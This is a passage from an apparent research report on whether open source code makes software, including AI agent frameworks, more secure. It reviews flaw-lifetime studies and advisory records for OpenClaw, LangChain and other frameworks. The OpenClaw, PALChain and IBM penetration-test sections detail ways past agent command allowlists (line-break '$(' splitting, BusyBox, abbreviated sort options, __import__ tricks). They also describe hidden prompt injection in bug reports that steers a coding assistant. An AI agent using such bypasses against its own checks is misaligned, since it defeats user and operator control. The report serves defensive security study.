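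AI agents allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give the same agent the same task twice and change only its access to the source. *MobileCybench* (2026) comes closest to a clean test. It had agents attack 13 Android apps under two conditions. In one, they had only the compiled app, the version that users install. In the other, they could also see the source. The researchers compared 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack, with two attempts at each.

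The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 combinations (29%) without the source and 41 (33%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code did equally well overall in both conditions, whether it ran on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The agents succeeded more often against two of the apps, OwnTracks and Termux, when they had no source.

If this result held generally, Anderson's λ, the factor by which hiding the source slows down a search, would be close to 1 instead of 3 to 5. But *MobileCybench* counted successes within two attempts rather than measuring how long each one took, so its figures don't translate directly into λ. It may also understate the value of source code, because Android apps are relatively easy to turn back into readable code. Several of these apps, including Termux and Home Assistant, are also open-source projects, so the models may have seen their code in training, which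 they wouldn't have done with a company's private agent.

Other kinds of compiled software are harder to read. *VulDec* (2026) notes that tools for finding flaws in source code tend to do worse, or fail, on code reconstructed from a compiled program. An agent that runs entirely on a company's servers is even harder to study, because outsiders don't have the compiled program.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without source code, but on different tasks. Without source code, six general-purpose models found only 4–8% of 118 known flaws in five running web applications. Browser-automation and traffic-inspection tools raised this to 10–19%. With source code, the models judged whether individual functions were vulnerable, and they wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. The difference in results is weak evidence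 about the effect of source access, because classifying a single function is much easier than attacking a whole application. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since they were promoting their own specialised models, which did better.

Access to the source doesn't guarantee that an AI will find anything. In *BountyBench* (2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues gave agents the code and running copies of 25 real systems. The best agents found a flaw in only 5% of the tasks, even with three attempts. When the researchers also supplied the full report of a particular flaw, the best agent could exploit it in 67.5% of cases. Agents have improved a great deal since then. CyberGym is a test of whether agents can reproduce known flaws, and *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a success rate of 84.5% on it for Claude Code, running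 the model GLM-5.3. Because the flaws are already known, that result is more comparable to the 67.5% than to the 5%.

Running a program may matter as much as reading its source code. *SWE-Test* (2026) measured how well agents could work out which inputs would reach a chosen part of a C or C++ program. Across seven versions of Claude Code, feedback on the agents' attempts raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. People who test a closed program on their own machines also get some of that feedback, because they can see how the program responds.

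A cleaner experiment would use agent software whose source had never been public, randomly assign equally capable reviewers to work with or without access to the source, and record the time to each discovery and any false alarms. None of these experiments does all of that. If the small gap in *MobileCybench* is typical, publishing an agent's source would give little extra help to either attackers or outside defenders. The case for open development would then rest more on attracting reviewers with different knowledge and letting them repair what they find.

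## How long flaws survive in ordinary open and closed software

Open projects publish their change history, so researchers can measure how long a flaw survived by tracing its repair back to the change that introduced it. In five large studies, the median lifetime ranged from about 14 months to three years. Much of that variation comes from the different methods researchers used to decide when each flaw began.

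### Dating the mistake

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter collected 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and dated each one by hand, reading old versions of the code to find where it first appeared. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If that system showed no improvement with age, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

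Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the earliest version in the study. At least 61% of the lines in the latest version had also not changed since 2.3, so the old code wasn't necessarily worse than the new code. The median lifetime of these older flaws was at least 2.6 years. The true figure is higher, since some flaws predated version 2.3 and others were still undiscovered in 2005.

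The number of old flaws left did seem to be falling. Developers dealt with 55 of the 87 in the first seven release periods of about six months each, and the other 32 in the next eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of discovery was declining, whereas Rescorla had been unable to rule out a constant rate. But nobody recorded how many people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest.

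Dating thousands of flaws by hand would take too long. Researchers can instead take the lines that a repair altered and run a version-control system's "blame" command, which lists when each line last changed. If a repair altered three lines last changed in 2018 and one last changed in 2010, the flaw could date from either year, and each study has its own rule for choosing.

Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used the most recent date, 2018 in this example, to get a lower bound on how long a flaw lasted. They applied this method to 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. In half of the projects, the median flaw had lasted more than 438 days. A third of all flaws had lasted over three years, and one in Kerberos, a system for network logins, over 21 years. Severe flaws did not have noticeably shorter lifespans than minor ones. The method can't date a flaw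 if its repair only adds lines, which excluded almost 23% of the repairs. Missing checks are probably underrepresented as a result, because developers can often fix them by adding a few lines.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues studied 3,663 flaws in 1,096 GitHub projects for *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*. They found that a flaw typically takes shape over several changes, and that half of the flaws survived for at least 511 days after the last of these. In a sample they checked by hand, 68% of the changes their method identified as contributing to a flaw had actually done so.

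In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020. The median lifetime of a flaw was 477 days, about half the earlier figure. This doesn't mean that people had begun finding flaws twice as fast, because Shi and colleagues counted from the release that contained the most recent change to the repaired lines. For example, one repair in 2017 deleted 63 lines from that year and one from about 2009. Their main rule dates the flaw to 2017, but counting from the oldest line would add about eight years to its lifetime. The newest and oldest lines gave the same date for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws.

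| Study | Software | Start of the lifetime | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, 87 older flaws | Release of version 2.3 | At least 2.6 years |
| Li and Paxson | 682 open projects | Most recent change to the repaired lines | 438 days (median project) |
| Iannone and colleagues | 1,096 GitHub projects | Last change that contributed to the flaw | 511 days |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 263 flaws | Release with the most recent change to the repaired lines | 477 days |
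| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 large open projects | Weighted average of the possible dates | 1,078 days |

### Four years on average

Alexopoulos and colleagues wanted an accurate average instead of a lower bound. Their method weights each possible date by the number of examined lines that point to it. In the four-line example, the estimate would be 2016. It also examines the code around newly added lines, so it can date some flaws that consist of a missing check.

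They tested it on 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, which the new method overestimated by 117 days and Li and Paxson's method underestimated by 347. Estimates for single flaws were poor, and their errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. These errors mostly cancel out in large groups, so the estimated average for 100 flaws has a margin of about 176 days either way.

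The main study covered 11 projects written mostly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVEs. The researchers matched 5,914 CVEs to their fixes and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years.

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
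| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| tcpdump (network monitor) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All 11 projects, by flaw | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against using flaw lifetimes to judge the quality of a project's reviewers, because lifetimes closely follow the age of the code. A project that keeps replacing its code has little code old enough to contain a ten-year-old flaw, so Chromium's shorter lifetimes don't establish that it has better reviewers than OpenSSL.

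The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is four years, the share of flaws that survive for *t* years is e^(−*t*/4), so 78% survive the first year, half survive 2.8 years, and 8% survive ten years. The real data are close to this, with 80% of the flaws lasting longer than 376 days. The fit is good up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the flaws, and gets worse after that.

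When flaw lifetimes are exponentially distributed, a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced yesterday. This is a little surprising, because in Anderson's model the easy flaws are found first and the remaining ones are harder to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the order of discovery within a project looks random. They also found no significant difference between types of flaw within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. Anderson could still be right about the hardest flaws, since they would survive longest and many may not have been found yet.

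The average age of the flaws that developers repaired rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this was probably because programmers kept adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them while the code grew older. The average could also rise because developers were clearing a backlog of old flaws, which would make the code safer. For example, if a project repairs ten one-year-old flaws every year, and a new tool then also finds ten that are 20 years old, the average rises from one year to 10.5. But clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, and it didn't.

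Encouragingly, the code found to be vulnerable was younger on average than the code as a whole, and in Chromium the gap was widening. Some of the oldest code may have matured to the point where few flaws remain.

Automated testing affected flaw lifetimes less than one might expect. Fuzzing, one form of it, became common in open-source projects around 2016. It should have raised the average lifetime at first by finding many old flaws, then lowered it by catching new ones quickly. Because fuzzers are particularly good at finding memory errors, Alexopoulos and colleagues compared memory flaws in Linux with all its other flaws. Both groups followed much the same trend, without the expected rise and fall.

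The history of Linux's USB drivers suggests why. A researcher found a batch of flaws there by fuzzing in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Each improvement in the tools exposed old mistakes that earlier rounds had missed. Fuzzing has still been very useful to Linux. One fuzzer, syzkaller, led to more than 3,000 repairs, but most of those bugs never received a CVE number, so the lifetime figures omit them.

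### Flaws that nobody had found yet

These studies count only flaws that somebody has found and repaired. Suppose programmers made 100 mistakes in 2016, and by 2026 reviewers had found and repaired 60 of them, after an average of three years. A study would report an average lifetime of three years. But the other 40 have already lasted ten years, so the average for all 100 will be at least 5.8 years.

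This also makes recent code look better than it is. In Shi and colleagues' data, OpenBSD's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, had a median lifetime of 1,073 days if introduced before 2011 and 603 days if introduced later. Reviewers may have improved, but the study ended in 2020, so it couldn't have recorded a lifetime of more than about five years for a mistake made in 2015. For the same reason, flaws found in an agent framework started in late 2025 will have short recorded lifetimes for years, however poor its review is.

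In 2026, AI systems found some of the flaws that had been missing from the data. The security company AISLE used AI to find all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in a January release, three of which dated from 1998 to 2000. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for playing and converting video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it.

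The OpenBSD flaw was in the code for most of the period that both OpenBSD studies cover, and neither study's count could include it. People who cared about security were reading that code throughout. They may have shared a blind spot. In the reviewer formula, adding more similar readers cannot overcome a shared blind spot.

These discoveries don't show that earlier review was useless. People report a 27-year-old flaw because its age is remarkable, while the thousands of flaws that human readers removed within months attract little attention. We should also expect a few very old flaws in so much code. If the exponential pattern held that far, about one in 700 of the flaws eventually found would last 27 years. The discoveries also don't show that closed code is better, since outsiders can't search its source in the same way.

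Heartbleed, the most famous flaw in open-source software, lasted about 27 months, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL flaws. It entered the OpenSSL code at the end of 2011, and the fix came out in April 2014. The flaw was a missing length check that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. Heartbleed was unusual mainly for the harm it could do. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of people maintained it.

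### How often two people find the same flaw

An engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently, within weeks of each other. Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws depends on such independent discoveries being rare. Ozment estimated their rate at nearly 8%, and later researchers had much more data.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software that included Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the rate was already about 14% after 60 days.

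Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploited them. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws.

Both results can be right. Many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android, some for rewards, and easy flaws get reported several times. The owners of the secret collection had a reason to choose flaws that others were unlikely to notice. An outsider who found one of those flaws and kept it secret would not have been counted.

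If these yearly rates stayed constant, then within five years others would find about 25% of the secret flaws and 56% to 67% of the flaws in the larger dataset. Rescorla's threshold for reporting was 50% or 80%, depending on how much harm secret attacks do, so the measured rates support reporting in some cases and are inconclusive in others. The measurements also predate AI reviewers, which probably raise the rates.

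### Open against closed

None of the lifetime studies includes closed software, because researchers need the change history to tell when a flaw was introduced. Researchers comparing open and closed projects have had to rely on information that becomes visible after a flaw is discovered, mainly published vulnerabilities and patches.

Schryen compared eight open and nine closed packages, choosing products with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. For vulnerabilities published by the end of January 2009, he checked whether a patch existed four weeks later. In the median open package, 17.6% of the vulnerabilities had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed package.

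The closed packages vary too much for this to be a clear win for open source. Microsoft had left 66% of the vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, but only 4% of those in Office 2003. Six of the nine closed packages were Microsoft products, so the closed median largely reflects Microsoft's patching. Apple had left 7% unpatched in Mac OS X and Oracle 13% in its database, both smaller shares than in the median open package. Microsoft also patched severe flaws first, which makes its backlog less alarming.

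Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than its style of development, but he noticed that none of the open packages had an extremely bad record. Open development might prevent the worst neglect because outsiders can write patches themselves, though eight packages are too few to be confident.

He found no significant difference in severity either. But the median share of highly severe flaws was 46% in the closed packages and 30% in the open ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 6% of the time. With 17 packages, a real difference could easily fail the usual test of significance, so the result doesn't prove that open and closed software are equally secure.

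The rate at which flaws become public is even harder to interpret. Schryen's *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009) found that flaws became public more often in the open packages in half of the comparisons, with no difference in the rest. For example, he later counted a new published flaw every five days in Firefox 2 and every 13 days in Internet Explorer 7. Either Firefox had more flaws or people were finding them faster, and only the second would support the many-eyes argument. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in both kinds of software and concluded that factors outside the software influence the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

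The evidence on patch speed is more favourable to open source. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source vendors. Publishing a flaw also made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This doesn't contradict Schryen, who looked at whether a patch existed by a certain date rather than how long it took. However, patch speed covers only the time taken to fix a flaw, not the time taken to find it.

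### The strong and weak forms of the argument

The lifetime studies refute Raymond's slogan, if it is read literally to mean that flaws in heavily used open software won't stay hidden for long. Half of the known vulnerabilities in Linux lasted more than 3.7 years, even though Linux has as many capable readers as any program. Schryen thought the OpenBSD median alone seemed to refute Raymond.

A weaker claim is that a given program's flaws are found sooner if its code is open than if it is closed. A four-year average for open code can't refute this, because nobody has measured how long the same flaws would have lasted in closed code, and it might have been two years or eight.

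Comparing open projects gives some indirect evidence of whether having more readers helps find flaws. If it does, popular projects should find theirs faster. Iannone and colleagues compared how long flaws survived with projects' GitHub stars and found only a weak correlation, which they considered inconclusive. Even programmers who work on the code may not notice its flaws. In CivetWeb, a small web server, developers changed one file 1,692 times before someone removed a flaw from it, and the repair altered two comparisons.

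Shi and colleagues found that flaws lasted an average of 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD during the first nine years they studied of each project, a difference that looks more promising for the argument. They suggest Firefox benefited from its much larger developer community, its test releases and its mature system for tracking bugs. But Firefox's nine years began in 2011 and OpenBSD's in 1998, when tools for finding flaws were worse. Firefox also had nearly ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code for most of that time, so finding flaws sooner did not make it the safer program.

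The decline in OpenBSD's old flaws is probably the best evidence here that review works, and OpenBSD's developers deliberately searched for security problems. The decline supports the claim that sustained review by people looking for vulnerabilities gradually removes them, which is narrower than Raymond's claim. A company can pay for that kind of review in private. Researchers would need the change histories of comparable closed programs to find out whether openness adds anything, and companies rarely publish those.

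## The advisory records of open-source agents

Open-source agents are too young for the kind of lifetime study researchers have done on OpenBSD and Linux. The agents' advisories are the best public record of the flaws people have found in them and how developers responded. OpenClaw has the largest record, and two earlier studies show what was normal before it.

### Agent flaws before OpenClaw

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 vulnerabilities from 50 of the most popular agent applications on GitHub. They searched the CVE catalogue, the projects' advisories and their public issue trackers, where developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Almost three-quarters of the flaws had a high or critical severity score.

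| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Number | Average CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Make the application run the attacker's code | 48 | 9.24 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 39 | 8.15 |
| Faulty authentication or authorisation | Act without the necessary permission | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch addresses that only it can reach | 20 | 7.41 |
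| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | Crash or overload the application | 16 | 6.52 |
| SQL injection | Change the commands sent to a database | 15 | 8.70 |
| Seven other types | Various | 28 | 3.10 to 8.32 |

Most of these flaws are of types that existed long before agents. Of the 221 flaws, 95 were in the user interface and had the same causes as flaws in any web application. Only 82 depended on parts that ordinary software lacks, such as the model or its prompts.

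The most common cause, with 52 flaws, was that the application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it. For example, LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, could turn a user's question about sales into a database command and run it. If an attacker typed an instruction to delete a table, the model wrote that command and LlamaIndex ran it. This combines a behavioural flaw, the model following the instruction, with a code flaw, the missing check between the model and the database.

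Developers acted on 159 of the flaws, taking a median of 11 days and at most 209. They ignored or disputed another 52 reports, and acknowledged ten without acting. However, their remedies worked in only 116 of the 159 cases (73%), even counting 12 that depend on users configuring the software correctly. The 11-day median therefore includes 43 remedies that left the flaw exploitable. Of these, 24 were filters that attackers could get around, and 17 amounted to a warning or a move to a package labelled experimental.

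One developer of Langflow, a tool for assembling agents, declined to add a sandbox to a component that ran Python code because "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer thought administrators should keep untrusted people away from the component instead.

*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examined 50 advisories published up to June 2025. Of these, 21 concerned applications built around a language model and 29 concerned inference frameworks, which run a model on the user's own hardware. The median time from the release of an affected version to the release of a fix was 41 days for the applications and 398.5 days for the frameworks. This interval approximates code lifetime, so it isn't comparable with the 11 days that developers took to respond in Shen and colleagues' data.

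The 398.5 days are probably an overestimate. Many advisories state only that a flaw affects every version before the fix, and in those cases Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed the flaw had been there since the project's first release. If a programmer added a flaw to vLLM, one of the inference frameworks, on 1 January 2025 and someone removed it on 1 March, its true lifetime would be 59 days, but counting from vLLM's first release in June 2023 would give 620.

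The researchers made this assumption for 14 of the 29 inference-framework flaws but only 5 of the 17 application flaws in the comparison, so the assumption also exaggerates the gap between the two groups. The longest lifetime in their data, 2,340 days, must come from Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, because the other two inference frameworks didn't exist before 2023.

### OpenClaw's first 629 advisories

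Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and then OpenClaw on 29 January. The first advisories appeared two days later. People may have found flaws earlier, since Suwansathit and colleagues note that the project attracted security researchers before it had a mature disclosure process.

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Average per day | Running total |
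|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 73 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | 223 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | 470 |

OpenClaw averaged about six advisories a day over the whole period. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ClawAudit, counted 602 by 15 May. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figure, 629, from a copy of GitHub's advisory database downloaded on 23 September. That was the most of any project in the database, followed by Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow with 421, in records that go back to 2017.

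By these totals, new OpenClaw advisories fell from more than four a day in late April and early May to about one every five days over the summer. But Segal and colleagues counted only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed, so a backlog of unreviewed ones could explain some of the drop.

Most of the flaws were in ordinary code around the model. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 121 concerned the gateway, 119 the adapters for messaging platforms, 77 the command policy and 69 the code that passes the agent's requests to its tools. Only 14 involved the text that the model reads, the connection to the model's provider or messages between agents.

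The first 73 advisories are credited to many different finders, although Suwansathit and colleagues call them a coordinated audit. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort checked who had reported each one. AISLE's AI system, the same one that searched OpenSSL, found 15 of the 73. A single GitHub user found nine, and finders outside the top six received 31 of the 75 credits. Fort is AISLE's chief scientist and was advertising its work, but the credits are public, so readers can check his count.

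The two extra credits mean that at most two of the 73 flaws, about 3%, were found by people from more than one of the groups in Fort's list. This rediscovery rate is low, but a second person had little time to find a flaw before the fix came out.

The most serious flaw AISLE found was in an optional extension for phone calls. The extension was supposed to accept calls only from approved numbers, but it compared only the ends of the numbers and accepted an empty caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Most of the other flaws AISLE found were also errors that gave people permissions they shouldn't have had.

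When Fort published the list in mid-February, AISLE had been searching for a couple of weeks and OpenClaw had already fixed all 15 flaws, so each fix took about two weeks at most. But AISLE had also reported other flaws that OpenClaw hadn't yet fixed. If a project waits for a fix before it publishes an advisory, its advisories leave out unfixed flaws and can make it look faster than it is.

### Judging a command by its text

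Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's developers patched three ways to get a forbidden command past the allowlist. They handled these as separate bugs, but all three had the same cause. The allowlist check inferred what a command would do from its text, and the command sometimes did something else when it ran.

One bypass of OpenClaw's command check used a line break. The shell runs any command written inside `$( )`, even in the middle of quoted text, so a safe-looking command can contain a dangerous one. The shell also deletes a backslash followed by a line break and joins the text on either side. An attacker could therefore put a backslash and a line break between the dollar sign and the bracket. The check didn't recognise the split `$(` as the start of a command, but the shell rejoined it and ran the command inside.

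Another bypass used BusyBox, a program that contains many smaller tools, including a shell. When a user chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw saved the program that the command started. For known launchers, such as `env`, it saved the program they launched instead, but it didn't treat BusyBox as a launcher. So once a user had approved `busybox sh -c 'whoami'`, which only prints a username, the agent could run any other command through BusyBox's shell without asking.

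The remaining bypass used `sort`, which puts lines of text in order. OpenClaw treated `sort` as safe but blocked its option `--compress-program`, which makes `sort` run another program. Many Linux tools accept a shortened option name if only one option matches it. OpenClaw's list of blocked options didn't include `--compress-prog`, so OpenClaw allowed it.

AISLE had reported two similar flaws earlier in February, and OpenClaw had fixed them. One let an attacker hide a command inside double quotes, and the other let an attacker use symbols that only the Windows command interpreter treats as special. GitLab's copies of the OpenClaw advisories describe several more. In one, the permitted tools `head` and `grep` could read private files because the shell expanded `*` and `$HOME` after the check. In another, OpenClaw checked one version of a command and ran a different one.

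Each fix closed one gap between how the check interpreted a command and what the computer would do with it, and the other gaps stayed open until somebody found them. Advisories about the command policy rose from 46 in a February snapshot to 77 in mid-April.

A more thorough repair is to avoid the shell. OpenClaw's developers did this to fix a different flaw, in code that saved login details on a Mac. The fixed code starts the program directly and passes it the data as plain text. Without a shell, line breaks and `$HOME` have no special meaning. But this wouldn't have stopped the BusyBox or `sort` bypasses, which depend on how those programs interpret their own arguments. Agents would also lose shell features they use all the time, such as feeding the output of one command into another.

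Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the check interpret commands as the shell and the programs would, and reject any it can't interpret. That would cover all three bypasses, but the developers would have to anticipate how every program a user might allow behaves.

Another 13 advisories arose because OpenClaw's adapters for Telegram, Discord and other platforms recognised approved senders by usernames or display names, which people can change. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and give orders to an agent that trusted Alice. OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram confirmed that matching by username worked, because the programmers had intended it as a feature. One shared function that accepted only permanent account numbers would have prevented all 13 flaws.

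Readers of OpenClaw's code found these flaws quickly, consistent with the many-eyes argument. But many of the flaws come from a few design decisions, so finding and fixing them one at a time is slower progress than the number of advisories suggests.

### The same pattern in other frameworks

LangChain, one of the most widely used agent frameworks, went through a similar cycle with PALChain, a component that answered arithmetic and logic questions by running Python code the model wrote. According to Shen and colleagues, PALChain originally ran any code, including commands that delete files. After researchers reported this, the developers banned certain functions. Researchers got around the ban with Python's `__import__()`. When the developers banned that too, researchers reached the same functions through features that let Python code inspect itself.

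One developer eventually conceded that a list of forbidden code could never guarantee safety. Permitting only a short list of operations would have been safer but made the component much less useful. LangChain moved the component to an experimental package instead.

PraisonAI, a much less famous agent framework, also had many advisories in 2026. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analysed the advisories from January to June for software on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. PraisonAI had 120, more than any other project, and 38 of them came out on one day in June. It had failed to neutralise the same `$( )` pattern that caused problems in OpenClaw. Of the 120 advisories, 83% were rated high or critical, and all listed a fixed version.

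Langflow was also among the seven AI packages with the most advisories. One of its advisories, for a flaw that let attackers run code remotely, listed neither a patched version nor a link to a fix.

On 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks at the Black Hat conference. The frameworks were LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Black Hat 2026* that the flaws were kinds that programmers learned to fix twenty years ago. In Microsoft's framework, one user could plant data in a saved conversation, and the data ran as code when another user returned to an earlier point in that conversation.

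Check Point explains how two of the flaws combined in LangGraph, which had about 46.5 million downloads in a month. LangGraph saves an agent's state after each step so that the agent can resume later. An application can request part of this history with a filter, which LangGraph inserted into a database command without sanitizing it. An attacker could therefore write a filter that controlled what data the database returned. Because of the second flaw, LangGraph then ran code hidden in that data, which gave the attacker control of the server.

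The attack worked only if an application let users set the filter and stored its history in one of two types of database. LangGraph's developers have fixed both flaws.

In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal said the whole project produced 21 findings and 12 CVEs. He and Porat had chosen these frameworks because they had seen very little security research on them, and they found a serious flaw in nearly every one. Most of the flaws were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check. As with Mailman, the code was public and popular, but few people had read it for security.

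Tal also described two critical flaws in software that Cloudflare uses to run customers' code and distributes for self-hosting. Cloudflare confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid rewards. It said the project's policy was not to publish an advisory or CVE, and it published neither, so advisory counts omit both flaws.

### Openness, popularity, AI finders or poor code

OpenClaw's many advisories were part of a general rise. GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in less than nine months of 2026, up from 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. Without OpenClaw's, the 2026 figure would still be 9,863.

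Openness alone can't explain the surge in advisories. OpenClaw had no advisories in December 2025 and more than twelve a day in late February, although its code was open throughout. LangChain and its related packages are also open, but they had six advisories in the first half of 2026, while PraisonAI had 120. Openness did affect the content of some reports. Several PraisonAI advisories follow an attacker's input through the source code line by line, which an outsider couldn't do with a closed program.

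Popularity fits OpenClaw's history better, because the advisories began just as the project became famous, but it doesn't fit the comparison with other frameworks. OpenClaw has about 46 times as many GitHub stars as PraisonAI but only about five times as many advisories, and Tal put LangChain's downloads at around 300 million a month. The number of advisories seems to depend on whether somebody decides to audit a project, and popularity is only one reason to do so.

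AISLE's AI system found a fifth of OpenClaw's first 73 flaws, but the other 58 would still have been a lot for a three-month-old project. Some of the other finders may also have used AI without mentioning it. Costa thinks the PraisonAI reports came from a systematic audit because so many have the same structure, but couldn't tell whether AI did it. Cheaper AI searches would also explain why advisories rose across the whole database, but so would a growing amount of hastily written code.

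Poor code is harder to measure, but Costa's data allow a comparison with Django, an open and widely used framework for building websites that anyone can examine with the same AI tools. Django had 16 advisories in the first half of 2026, while Open WebUI, an interface for language models, had 78. Among AI packages, 71% of advisories were rated high or critical, compared with 40% for web applications and frameworks. Costa's employer sells a vulnerability database and benefits from alarm about AI packages. But a check of 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories found that 96% listed a fixed version, so few look spurious.

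Part of the difference in severity comes from what agents can do, since a missing permission check is more dangerous in a program with access to a shell. But OpenClaw also lacked some protections from the start. It could run an agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment meant to protect the rest of the computer. However, it passed along the container's settings without checking them, so an attacker who could influence them could turn off the isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

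The most likely explanation is that agent frameworks contained many flaws that were easy to find, and that people began looking for them because the frameworks became famous and AI searches became cheap at about the same time. The frameworks may be poor only because they are young. Django's developers have had about twenty years to remove the kinds of mistake that people are now finding in agents.

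### Why a young project's flaws look short-lived

OpenClaw was about five months old on 15 April 2026, so no flaw in its own code could have lasted longer than that. A simple model shows how strongly a project's age limits the flaw lifetimes researchers can record.

Suppose programmers add flaws to a new project at a steady rate, and people find them in the exponential pattern described earlier. A researcher then measures the lifetimes of all the flaws found in the first five months.

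| True average lifetime | Share of flaws found after five months | Average lifetime of the flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5% | 50 days |
| 1 year | 18% | 47 days |
| 2 months | 63% | 33 days |

Reviewers in the bottom row find flaws 24 times as fast as those in the top row, but the recorded average falls only from 50 days to 33. The important difference is in the middle column, which the researcher can't observe because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A project's 470 advisories might cover most of its flaws or only a twentieth of them.

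New frameworks can contain old flaws in the libraries they use. Tal said that CrewAI relied on a PDF reader with a weakness that had existed since 2005. CrewAI's developers wanted only to extract text, and he doubted they realised that the library also processed images, fonts and other content that an attacker could exploit.

Researchers could get around the age problem by tracking flaws introduced in a single month. For example, they could count how many of the flaws added to OpenClaw in January 2026 are found in each later year. If people kept searching but found few new ones after 2026, reviewers probably caught most of them early. The apparent slowdown since May would fit that outcome, but also a loss of interest in OpenClaw.

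## What penetration tests and a source leak show about closed agents

OpenClaw's advisories can't show whether closed agents have fewer flaws or only fewer published ones. Outsiders seldom get to read a closed agent's code, but IBM researchers did for a security test in 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source code public.

### IBM's penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests of unnamed closed agent products. The team wanted to know whether companies' stricter coding standards and formal reviews prevented the flaws that researchers kept finding in open agents.

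The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub projects. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant reads the report and its comments, copies the project's code to a server and suggests a fix. It can also write the code change. The testers had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack.

Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it. GitHub's formatting let the testers hide these instructions from human readers, but the assistant processed the raw text, which included them. A developer could therefore approve a report by tagging it without knowing about the hidden instructions. When a report contradicted the project's code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so an attacker could invent an error and lead the assistant to make a harmful fix.

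The testers also found flaws in the code. The assistant could run only commands on an allowlist, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. But several permitted programs had lesser-known features that start other programs, and the testers used these to run any command they wanted on the server. Because the server was poorly isolated, they could also reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant.

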